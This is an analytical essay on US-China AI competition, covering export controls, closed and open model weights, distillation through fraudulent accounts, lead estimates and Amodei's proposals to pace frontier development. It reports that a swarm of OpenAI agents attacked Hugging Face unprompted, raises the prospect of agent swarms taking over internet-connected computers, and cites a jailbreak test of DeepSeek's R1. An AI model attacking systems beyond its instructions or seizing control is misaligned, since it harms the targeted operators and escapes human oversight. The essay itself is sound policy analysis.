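In September 2026 Trump called fears of AI taking over a "hoax" that might serve China. He softened his tone after his party lost both houses of Congress in November. In a *60 Minutes* interview, he said he did not mind guardrails but would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned that some AI executives see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable.

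He also claimed that China has no guardrails. That is wrong about public chatbots, which must pass safety tests, but closer to the truth about what Chinese developers are allowed to build.

If the case against slowing down depended on China refusing limits, Chinese cooperation should weaken it. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump repeated his opposition to regulation, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. A day later he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reported. He did not suggest that the agreement made rules at home safer to adopt. The guardrails may be too vague to count as a real Chinese concession, but his remarks suggest that he wants the United States to lead regardless of what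 China agrees to.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Abiri's title refers to what happens when each government drops its rules because it expects the other to do the same. Both then face the dangers that the rules were meant to prevent. As in the stag hunt, expecting a rival to race is enough to make racing the best choice.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could help to cause one. Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure.

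Some Chinese engineers do describe such pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes specialised code at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year. He keeps building it because other companies would carry on without him, and says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He adds that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer does not set Chinese policy, but American companies reason similarly. A July 2026 statement on pacing AI, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published on his website, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

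It is harder to show that the rhetoric causes the race. China set its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, well before most of these speeches. Rivalry over Taiwan and trade would continue even if politicians stopped using the word "race". In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, reading an article that urged the United States to stay ahead did little to change Americans' views, although leaders may react differently.

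Abiri therefore asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race is real. He examines three assumptions behind the case for deregulation.

1. Speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up permanent safeguards for a temporary advantage. But a short lead is also easy to lose. A government that is only a few months ahead has more reason to worry about any delay.

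2. Rules slow companies down. Abiri says that clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and points to carmakers that did well under environmental standards. As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A rule that requires an incident report may cost almost nothing, but a cap on training is supposed to slow companies down, so the car industry is a poor guide to its effects.

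3. Getting ahead makes a country safer. Abiri thinks that deregulation would leave it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody controls. This is his best argument, because a lead over China does not protect Americans from a model that an American company has failed to control.

A race could also provoke a conflict before either side wins. According to a 2025 analysis cited in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies' work if it thought they were close to AGI. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a lead consists of, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories.

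### Closed weights, secret research and restricted access

The argument against sharing covers several different practices. A developer can keep a model's weights to itself, so that people can use the model only through the developer's servers. It can stop publishing its research. It can also refuse to serve certain customers. Each practice denies a rival something different:

| Form of closure | What a rival loses | How it might get round this |
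|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | The ability to run and alter the model itself | Stealing the weights or copying the model's behaviour |
| Secret research | Methods that make training cheaper or better | Spying, hiring staff or rediscovering the methods |
| Restricted access | Use of the model, and answers to learn from | Fake accounts and intermediaries |

The best-known case for secret research is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that American laboratories guarded their discoveries so badly that they were in effect giving them to China. A stolen model soon goes out of date, but a country that steals a training method can use it to build every later model more cheaply. He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced work within a few years.

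Aschenbrenner did not rule out an agreement. He thought a secure lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. Once China could see it was losing, he thought, the United States should offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. Salib's prediction that China would reject permanent second place is a problem for this plan, because China's leaders would have to accept the deal when it looked most like surrender.

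Concern about open weights grew in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. Their system, ChatBIT, was built to gather and analyse military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not take back a file that anyone could download. Still, the model was already old, and the researchers had trained it further on only about 100,000 military conversations. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was.

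If American companies stopped publishing model weights, China's army would lose less today than it once would have, because it can now use Chinese models. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the army has already bought systems based on DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule meant to control exports of both chips and model weights. Close allies could buy advanced American chips fairly freely, most other countries, including India, faced limits, and China and other adversaries could not buy them. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

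Because the rule exempted open-weight models, a company would have needed permission to send a closed model to a data centre in India, but not to publish the same model for anyone to download. The officials who wrote the rule judged that no open model had yet reached the threshold, so the exemption made little difference at the time.

Trump's Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Officials said the rule would stifle American innovation and offend the countries in the middle group. Supporters of the repeal worried that those countries would buy from China instead. So both administrations cited competition with China, Biden's to justify restricting exports and Trump's to justify allowing them.

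Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra (2025), in testimony for Anthropic to the US Senate, said Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have done so. In June 2026, a suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models affected far more than Chinese-owned companies.

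Developers restrict access partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Tokenfeed's *Anthropic warns Washington* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*.

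These figures come from a company that competes with the three it accuses. They also measure how much the accounts used Claude, not how much the Chinese models improved. A few million well-chosen examples could teach a model much more about programming than the same number of ordinary conversations.

### Competition with China as a reason to share

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, although it left the decision to them. The plan argued that such models could become worldwide standards in business and research, which would give the United States influence abroad. In August 2026 Meta released a new open-weight model, and Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers to such releases. CoinGape reported that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft have all opposed restrictions on open weights. All three have commercial reasons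 to do so. Nvidia, for instance, can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

Supporters of openness worry that if American companies keep their models closed, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. At a 2026 summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A free model is more useful to India, whose diplomats ask for equitable access, than a promise of access to an American model, because Washington could withdraw that access.

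Anthropic thinks this worry is exaggerated. It says in its paper that businesses use Chinese open models much less than closed frontier ones, and that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models to themselves. Downloads are a poor measure of influence, because a download for a student's experiment counts as much as one for a bank's main system. But Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this dispute too.

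The safety argument against open weights does not depend on China, because anyone, including a criminal in a democracy, can download a model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. If China adopts its draft export controls and applies them to open releases, both countries might stop publishing their most dangerous models even without an agreement.

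### How large the lead is

The benefit of keeping AI models closed depends partly on how far behind China is. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Arguments about China often cite this figure, but it doesn't measure how far behind China is, because some open models are American and some of China's best models are closed.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China itself is six to seven months behind. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so if both estimates used the same method and date, China should not be further behind than open models as a whole. The difference is a sign of how rough such measurements are. Both estimates also compare models that companies have released or described, and a laboratory may have a better one in internal use.

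Suppose that the United States stopped improving its models for a year and China did not. China would first draw level with the best American models, and then move ahead at whatever pace it could manage with nobody to copy:

| American lead at the start | China keeps its old pace | China then slows to half its pace | China cannot advance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 8 months ahead | China 4 months ahead | Level |
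| 6 months | China 6 months ahead | China 3 months ahead | Level |
| 12 months | Level | Level | Level |

A year-long pause by the United States alone would therefore be risky with a lead of four or six months, unless China depends almost entirely on copying. A four-month pause or a modest slowdown would be much less risky. With a six-month lead, American developers could work at half speed for a year before China caught up.

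ChinaTalk describes China as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. Chinese laboratories can do this through distillation, but also by using efficient methods that American ones have already tested, reading researchers' blogs, buying the same specialised training data more cheaply, or stealing secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this help China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind, so perfect closure might add about seven months to the American lead, but no government can stop people from exchanging ideas socially.

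This also suggests that an American slowdown would slow China too. Suppose drafting saves Chinese laboratories six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the American lead might hardly change. The lead would shrink more if the government restricted the companies' computing power, but according to ChinaTalk, the United States would probably stay ahead.

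ChinaTalk's reason is that each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a company normally quadruples its computing power every year, losing half of it delays the company by six months. That delay is serious when the lead is only six or seven months, but it happens only once, and the company can then grow at its earlier rate. The delay would be longer if having fewer chips also slowed the company's research.

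If American companies stopped all copying, their lead might grow to more than a year, which would leave room for a longer slowdown. But China would then be progressing on its own, so a slowdown in the United States would no longer slow it. These are rough estimates from one analysis. Chinese developers might also become more inventive if they had nobody to follow.

Even a few months' head start can help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have started looking for the same bugs then. This is a good reason to delay wide access to a dangerous model, but it would apply equally if no rival state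 existed.

### Export controls in place of an agreement

Export controls appeal to people who expect China to refuse or cheat, because the controls don't need China's consent to limit what it can build. In January 2025, Amodei called them "existentially important" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Earlier that month, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strict controls and faster American development in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal.

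Anthropic's 2026 paper sets a target for democracies of a 12 to 24 month lead by 2028, which it argues they could secure if the United States tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation. Its main evidence is the gap in computing power. It cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies have also said a shortage of chips holds them back.

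China has stayed within months of the frontier despite several years of export controls. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented computing power abroad and distillation. That may be correct, but it makes the effect of the controls hard to test, because a large gap counts as proof that they work and a small one as proof that they need tightening. A better test would be whether the gap grows after the government closes a particular loophole.

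One such test may be coming. Business Standard reported that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that would require licences in connection with data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there remotely. Trump has also threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that China would take them.

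American policy has been inconsistent, though. The government has rejected safety rules because they might help China catch up, yet in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a better chip, the H200. The government is probably also thinking about American companies' sales. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted in early 2025 that Anthropic wanted stronger controls than Microsoft and Nvidia did.

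Anthropic argues that a large US lead would also help safety. When rivals are nearly level, it says, companies feel more pressure to skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. And it thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but greater hostility makes it less so. Controls can increase both the lead and hostility. If they doubled the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and hostility from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level, which is its lead divided by hostility, would still be 0.6.

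The idea that China would negotiate more readily from far behind has less support. A state with little hope of catching up on its own might accept a deal in return for technology, as in the model behind *The IAEA Solution*. But the history of nuclear arms suggests the opposite, since China has refused to discuss reductions while it has far fewer warheads than the United States and Russia.

A lead also makes a country safer only if it uses the extra time for safety work. Export controls don't make American models easier to control. If the United States gained an extra year over China and spent it building more powerful systems at full speed, those systems would be no less dangerous.

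### Secrecy and the transparency an agreement would need

Keeping model weights closed does not rule out inspection, since inspectors can check a cap on training without either government publishing its weights. Closed weights could even make an agreement easier to keep, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

Secret research makes a cap on training computation harder to verify, because better methods let a developer train a more capable model under the same cap. An inspector who only counts operations can't tell how capable the resulting model is. Each government would suspect the other of hiding such methods, and neither could disprove the suspicion without revealing discoveries it wanted to protect.

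Aschenbrenner expected a secret government project, which would be even harder to check. Its staff would hold security clearances and could go to prison for speaking to outsiders, so the United States would lose some of the openness that is supposed to make a democracy's promises easier to verify. China would also have reason to assume the worst, as American planners did when Khrushchev boasted about missiles and refused to show them.

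Restricted access has made American AI companies less open than Chinese ones in one respect, although that does not make the Chinese state more open. American and British researchers can download many Chinese models and test them without permission, but Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the best American models, and the companies' rules may prevent them from even using one.

If companies kept new models for an extra six months before release, as in ChinaTalk's example, almost nobody outside those companies would have seen the best systems in the world. Meanwhile, the companies could use them to build their successors. Longer delays would therefore better protect the public from misuse, but leave foreign governments less sure of what the United States had.

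One answer is to show the secrets to a few trusted people. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to employees' access. They would check whether it followed its own safety rules during training as well as after a model was finished. A company can do this without giving its weights or methods to a competitor. But China would have little reason to believe evaluators chosen by an American company, and Anthropic would have good reason to refuse evaluators chosen by China. An international agreement would still require evaluators or equipment that both governments could trust.

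### Where Amodei's call for pacing leaves the argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still holds that authoritarian states must not lead in AI, but he no longer concludes that democracies should go as fast as they can. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet.

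In his plan, companies would first admit permanent outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination may be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to reach whatever agreement with authoritarian governments they could verify. He says the steps need not happen strictly in that order, so American companies could slow down before China agreed to anything.

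Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows, as Bauschard recounts. If they slowed more, Amodei fears, China would take risks that American companies had avoided and could gain the military power to dominate democracies. He told CBS that the hardest dilemma for his plan would arise if China decided not to slow down, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026).

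Amodei says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But if China is six or seven months behind and keeps its pace, American companies can delay their own progress by only that long before China catches up. A delay of a year or two would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is what Anthropic hopes to achieve with tighter controls. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it had less to copy.

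This helps explain the same essay's request that Washington not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But that request makes an agreement with China, the third part of the plan, harder to reach.

The plan also has domestic critics on opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. This is a reason for a government to set the pace instead of Anthropic, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

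In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The proposed law would bind American companies whether or not China adopted a similar one.

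Congress may be more receptive than before. The Democrats who won control in November include supporters of much stricter measures, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). Trump has said he would work with Democrats on AI safety as long as the United States stays ahead. He and the Democrats would have to agree on how much of that lead, if any, the country is willing to give up.
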